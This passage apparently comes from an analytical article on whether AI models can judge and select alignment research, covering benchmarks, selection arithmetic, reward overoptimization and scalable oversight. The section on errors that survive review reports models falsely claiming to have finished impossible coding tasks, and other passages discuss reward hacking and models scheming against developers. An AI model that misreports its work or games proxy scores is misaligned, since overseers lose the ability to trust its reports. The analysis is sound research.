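The models preferred proposals they considered important, but their importance ratings were poor predictors of the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences much better, but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that always picking the proposal a model rated more novel would match the researchers about two-thirds of the time, compared with 60% for Fable 5.

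The rule might not work as well on new proposals, because it comes from the answers to the same 92 pairs. It may also reflect how Baig and colleagues made the proposals. Selecting for similarity to existing work left few novel proposals, and researchers were instructed to penalize ideas that a well-known paper had already covered. Still, the pattern resembles one in the novelty tests, where GPT-5 could describe what was new in an idea but not how much it mattered. In both cases, the models could identify the relevant features but gave them the wrong weights. A model could learn the right weights from examples, if there were enough of them.

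### Ten minutes per proposal

Some readers objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or context to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes rating 15 proposals on their own and another 60 minutes discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Most models wrote no more than a few thousand words of reasoning per answer, and they couldn't search the literature. The lack of search probably made a difference, since 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them didn't know about earlier work.

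The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models didn't. When researchers were strongly confident and had scored two proposals from different questions at least two points apart, they agreed with others on 59% of pairs before the discussion and 79% after it. Fable 5's 60% is close to the first figure and well below the second, though the comparison is rough because these figures aren't based on the same pairs.

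A model might get some of the benefit of a discussion by reasoning for longer. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, but most models didn't. Baig and colleagues did not test whether a discussion between several models would help.

They also ran a small trial in a real selection process. In December 2025, they had an earlier system write 40 proposals and entered the two they liked best in the first round of selection for the fellows' projects, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. None of the selectors noticed. The two proposals came 37th and last out of 74. Two proposals can't show how good the system was, but it is striking that the selectors ranked last a proposal that their colleagues had picked as one of the best two out of 40.

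### Predicting the rest of a paper

Another way to test a model's taste is to hide part of a published alignment paper and ask the model what the authors did next. This requires no raters. In July 2026, experimenters tried it with four papers from earlier that year. They left each paper's main finding visible but removed the follow-up experiments, including those that rule out a less interesting explanation. Seven models then proposed up to 64 experiments for each paper. Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment, counting a match only if both changed the same thing in the same way.

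The results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden results for one paper but only two of seven for another. The five they missed connected the main finding to an existing training technique that the visible part of the paper gave little reason to think of. Even when the experimenters revealed one of those five, the models rarely found any of the others. Fable 5 never did better on average than Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model.

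Allowing 64 proposals is generous, since a laboratory would have to run all of those experiments to get the benefit. The test also gives no credit for a good experiment that the researchers didn't think of or couldn't afford. For the second paper, several of the proposals that failed to match looked sensible. One would have tested whether an investigator who hadn't seen the training data could discover what triggered the model's bad behavior. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks taste, or that the researchers made an unusual choice.

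### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Models have improved quickly at designing experiments for a fixed problem. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts. They also tested 20 models released since 2023. The best models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Progress did not speed up when Jaffe and Sherburn measured final scores instead of compute.

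On TASTE, scores didn't clearly rise between models released in October 2025 and July 2026. One likely reason for the difference from Jaffe and Sherburn's test is that a model there sees the result of each experiment before designing the next, so it can recover from a bad guess. A model choosing between two proposals gets no such feedback, because it would take somebody months of work to produce results from either one. Another possible reason is that TASTE has few pairs, so an improvement from 52% to 60% would be hard to tell from luck.

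Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar contrast in political economy. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in computer science, where models' proposals matched researchers' later papers more closely on problems than on methods. But a model can match what people publish by suggesting the obvious next problem, whereas Hall and Myers were looking for questions that improved on an expert's. It isn't clear whether models are worse at choosing problems or methods in alignment research. The researchers who rated Baig's proposals scored the question and the approach separately, but the benchmark's labels use only the overall score.

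## What do the results imply for choosing alignment research automatically?

A laboratory with 100 proposals and the staff for one project can use an imperfect judge, as long as the proposal it ranks first is better, on average, than one picked at random. How much better depends on the judge's accuracy and the number of proposals.

### What a weak judge is worth

Suppose that the true values of ideas and a judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. If someone draws two ideas at random, the judge ranks them correctly with probability

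1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The best model's 60% accuracy on TASTE therefore implies a correlation, r, of about 0.31, and the 77% estimated for experienced researchers implies about 0.75. A judge's favorite idea is expected to beat the average idea by r times as much as the best idea in the set does. The best of 100 ideas is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the model's favorite should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average and an experienced researcher's about 1.9.

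| Ideas to choose from | 60% judge | 77% judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Generating more ideas is a poor substitute for judging them well. The 60% judge would need about a billion ideas to match what the 77% judge gets from 100. The idea that the 60% judge ranks highest out of 100 also has about a one in five chance of being worse than the average idea, compared with about one in 200 for the 77% judge.

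Even so, a gain of 0.8 standard deviations could be worth a lot. The proposals that Baig and colleagues used as models were for four-month projects with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 a month for computing, so a bad choice is expensive. The gain is larger if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. If the natural logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 60% judge's top choice is worth about twice as much as the average idea, and the 77% judge's top choice is worth about five times as much.

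These figures are probably too high for alignment research. The formula applies to random pairs, but the TASTE pairs were chosen for clear differences, which are easier to judge. If the ideas in each pair were two standard deviations apart in true value, accuracies of 60% and 77% would mean correlations of only 0.18 and 0.46, and the favorites out of 100 would be 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations above average. The best model's 60% is also only narrowly above chance, and the other 18 models' scores are compatible with guessing, in which case their favorites would be no better than random picks. Noise in the labels has the opposite effect, because it makes a judge look worse than it is. But the labels record what researchers prefer, and if those preferences are only loosely related to an idea's value, the gain would be smaller.

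### When ideas are written to please the judge

The arithmetic also holds only if the ideas aren't written to get high scores from the judge. A model that learns to write ideas that score well may find the few kinds of idea that the judge badly overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example that applies easily to research proposals. Suppose 49% of a model's proposals are strong, with a true quality of 0.9, and 49% are fair, with a quality of 0.6. The other 2% are impressive but empty, with a quality of 0.4. A judge scores the three kinds 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. When it compares two proposals of different kinds, it is right 92% of the time, because the empty ones are rare. But a laboratory that picks the proposal the judge scores highest from a long list will usually get an empty one.

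| Proposals to choose from | Average true quality of the favorite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. They needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they let one large reward model define the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized answers against the smaller ones, either by keeping the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning. The small model's score kept climbing, while the true score rose and then fell. When they kept the best of n answers, the true score followed

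R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which the judge's flaws eat into it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on up to 1,000 answers, and then used it to predict what would happen with up to 60,000.

They also proved that bell-shaped noise can't cause the fall. If a judge's score is the true value plus such noise, choosing answers with higher scores always raises the true value on average, though by less than it raises the score. This is why the table for the 60% and 77% judges shows only gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, a judge that has learned that longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

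*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on legal reasoning against a proxy score, the score rose but the model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

A flawed judge doesn't always cause such a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates everything equally still ranks it all correctly. The danger comes from errors that favor something a model can easily produce. The reviewing models that gave higher ratings to more assertive claims of novelty made this kind of error, since any model can write assertively.

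More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran experiments like Gao's with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is only 1.4 times as large for 300,000 comparisons as for 600. The pattern held even when a third of the labels were wrong. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimization, measured by d², grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, a judge trained on TASTE's 92 pairs could withstand about a third as much optimization as one trained on the 720,341 citation pairs. The rule may overestimate how much the smaller set allows, because Gao and colleagues found that their judges barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000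 comparisons.

Developers can also collect fresh human verdicts on the new ideas and retrain the judge. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this makes scores diverge from quality more slowly, but each round helps less than the one before. In Gao's formula for repeated retraining, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10.

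A laboratory with a weak judge should therefore use it to choose among ideas that people or models wrote without access to its scores. Training an idea generator to score well with the judge, as Tong and colleagues did with citations, is much riskier in a field where nobody can quickly check whether the ideas are good.

### Many laboratories, one judge

Even without any such training, a judge that many laboratories share could narrow what a field studies, because the laboratories would all favor the same proposals. The closest large study concerns AI tools rather than judges. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. They represented each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and measured how far samples of papers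 spread from their center. Papers that used AI spread 4.63% less than papers that didn't. Later papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than those that cited the same non-AI paper.

Individual scientists had good reason to use the tools anyway, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. AI use in a field was related to the amount of available data, but hardly at all to the field's popularity or funding. If the same happens in alignment research, projects with ready-made benchmarks will crowd out those without them.

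Hao and colleagues can't show that AI caused the narrowing, and most of the papers used older machine learning methods, such as classifying images. AI can also broaden research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with no known structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied the missing data for neglected subjects, whereas a judge trained on past verdicts has few examples to learn from on such subjects.

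### Errors that survive review

In the cases above, somebody eventually found out that the judge was wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that in alignment research, people may not find this out until it is too late, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a bus in a picture, though nobody can fully define what one looks like. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgment is systematically wrong. According to the paper, these include steering a body of research, deciding what tests on today's models reveal about later ones, and combining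 many findings into an overall estimate of whether a new model is safe.

Suppose a model writes 100 research plans, 20 with obvious flaws and 10 with flaws that reviewers miss. If developers train it on reviewers' approval, it will learn to avoid the obvious flaws, but plans with hidden flaws will get the same reward as sound ones. The remaining flaws will then be the ones reviewers miss. If a persuasive but flawed plan is easier to write than a sound one, hidden flaws will also become more common. Bowkis and colleagues note that models already present failures as successes. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks, the model falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors today, but this may become more difficult as the tasks get harder.

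The errors are also likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share their training. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. A reader who checked every paper and found no mistakes could still be far too confident that the model is safe.

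Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this process, because researchers might discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous model.

How far this applies to choosing proposals depends on whether researchers' judgments are merely noisy or also share a bias, which averaging can't remove. The low agreement among the TASTE researchers shows that their judgments were very noisy, but not whether they also shared a bias. Choosing a bad project is less dangerous than making a bad safety assessment, since it mostly wastes time. But a laboratory's choice of projects also determines what evidence it has later. If its judge favors studies that tend to give reassuring results, the safety assessment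 will be too optimistic even if every study is sound.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to train models on a related task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn their faults. And to find out whether the skill has carried over, someone would have to evaluate the new designs, which people are bad at. The same problem arises when a laboratory chooses alignment projects using judges that predict benchmark results.

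The second remedy, called scalable oversight, is to break a hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two models argue for opposite answers until a person only has to settle one small point. However, some of the smaller questions still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about an ordinary one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods can't combine them properly. Breaking up the problem still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether people do so in alignment research.

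### Where experiments are cheap

A more optimistic view is that models don't need much taste if they can try nearly everything. The best evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, saw the scores and tried again for up to 48 hours. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

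Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

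A second comparison is more informative about taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. So when trials were this easy to run, an experienced researcher's sense of where to start made no measurable difference.

The arithmetic of selection helps explain why. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, and trying an idea reveals its true value. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the laboratory's final choice should be if it tries only the judge's favorite, and if it tries the judge's top ten and keeps the best.

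| How it chooses what to try | One trial | Ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1.5 |
| 60% judge | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 77% judge | 1.9 | 2.4 |

A good judge adds 1.1 standard deviations over a poor one when a laboratory runs one trial, but only 0.4 when it runs ten. A laboratory with a poor judge and ten trials does slightly better than one with a good judge and a single trial.

The approach may work on more capable models too. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet had been optimizing its score on that audit, so the comparison is biased toward its solution.

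These results don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already made the fuzzy judgments by deciding which ten failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them. Those decisions affected the results, since agents that worked with only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalize. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Some failures may also appear only after a model has worked for days, and nobody could run 150 trials of that length in a weekend.

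The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than the number of trials suggests. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model rated as novel, the benchmark scores were as good or better. In a separate open-ended audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So the usual approach was not always the best one, even though the agents had little reason to try others.

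In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to raise a metric; normal science, where experiments or proofs can settle most questions; and conceptual research, where people can do little but think. He counts much alignment research as normal science and expects that people can evaluate it fairly well. He proposes automating that part first and using the extra labor to develop and test ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether debate helps people spot bad arguments.

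This is a sensible order, but it depends on being able to separate the two kinds of work. In the LessWrong discussion of *can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual progress more than Carlsmith allows. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Someone would have to work out what each number represented before new measurements could settle such a conflict. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty when two tests of honesty give conflicting results.

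### How much there is to learn from

A laboratory that wanted to train a judge on alignment research would have far fewer examples than developers have had in other fields.

| Collection | Size | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 720,341 pairs of papers | Citations |
| Bao and colleagues | 25,139 sets of ratings | Scientists |
| Wen and colleagues | 6,000 pairs of ideas | Benchmark results |
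| Gong and colleagues | 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field | Journal tiers |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,601 training methods | Benchmark results |
| Baig and colleagues | 540 scores for 135 proposals | Ten researchers |

Finding enough experienced researchers to score proposals would be harder than paying them. Each score in the last row took about ten minutes of a researcher's time, including discussion. Four scores for each of 5,000 proposals would take about 3,300 hours, which would cost $500,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the work would take 100 experienced researchers 33 hours each. Carlsmith warns that alignment is a young field with few experts to give feedback and few examples of good work.

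Ratings worth learning from are also hard to get. Among confident researchers who had discussed proposals for the same question, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when Baig and colleagues counted only pairs scored at least two points apart, but this left only 18 of the 58 pairs. A developer who filters this way gets cleaner labels for easy comparisons but almost none for close ones. Baig and colleagues recommend asking researchers to rate proposals only in their own specialties, which should reduce misunderstandings.

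A judge trained on everyone's ratings won't settle disagreements about what future AI systems will be like, such as whether models will scheme against their developers. A laboratory could instead train a separate judge for each side. A proposal that both judges rate highly is a fairly safe choice. If the judges disagree about a proposal, the laboratory can see which question it needs to think about. The set of ratings is already small, so splitting it this way would only be practical with a much larger collection.

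### Using a judge that is often wrong

A weak judge is safest when it only removes the worst proposals. Under the same assumptions as before, a judge that picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time has about a 20% chance of losing the best of 100 ideas if it discards the half it ranks lowest. If it discards only the lowest tenth, the chance is under 2%. Human reviewers are also better at recognizing weak work than at picking the best, so they can check these rejections more reliably than a list of winners.

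A laboratory could also let the judge decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. This worked well for Gong's management pitches, but it requires a judge whose confidence is justified. Even the TASTE researchers' confidence wasn't a good guide until they had discussed the proposals. A judge can also be confidently wrong about an unusual idea that resembles a familiar bad one, and people who see only the uncertain cases will never notice. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the confident rejections. If 5% of those rejections are mistakes, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one, although the reviewers still have to recognize it.

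Reserving some money for ideas that the judge scored low would give a more direct check, because the laboratory would find out how those ideas turn out. Otherwise it learns only about ideas the judge scored high, and retraining on those results can't correct the judge's biases. The reserve would make the funded ideas only slightly worse on average. Suppose a laboratory funds ten of 100 ideas and fills two of the places at random from those the judge would have turned down. With a 60% judge, the average value of the ten falls by about 0.1 standard deviations, and with a 77% judge by about 0.2. The reserve therefore lowers the average least when the judge is weak, which is also when the laboratory most needs to learn about the judge's mistakes. But a laboratory would learn very little from two projects a year, so several would have to pool their results.

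Completed projects are the most promising source of better labels because their outcomes don't depend on what reviewers find persuasive. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving models the notes, code and meeting records from projects that finished after the models' training data ends, and comparing how well models and people continue the work. Unlike published papers, such records include the ideas that failed. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast whether a method will work, so that laboratories can reserve long experiments for the methods most likely to succeed. This training could start with their own 1,601 scored methods, but many are variations on a few approaches, so they contain less information than 1,601 independent methods would.

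Such a forecaster couldn't choose the problem, but another of Chen's proposals comes closer to judging which problems matter. Developers would train a model to predict new or rare failures in the next generation of AI systems, using only what was known about the current one, and check its predictions against past generations. The label would be whether a problem turned out to be real, rather than whether researchers found it interesting. But there have been only a few generations to learn from, and the labels would miss any unnoticed failures.
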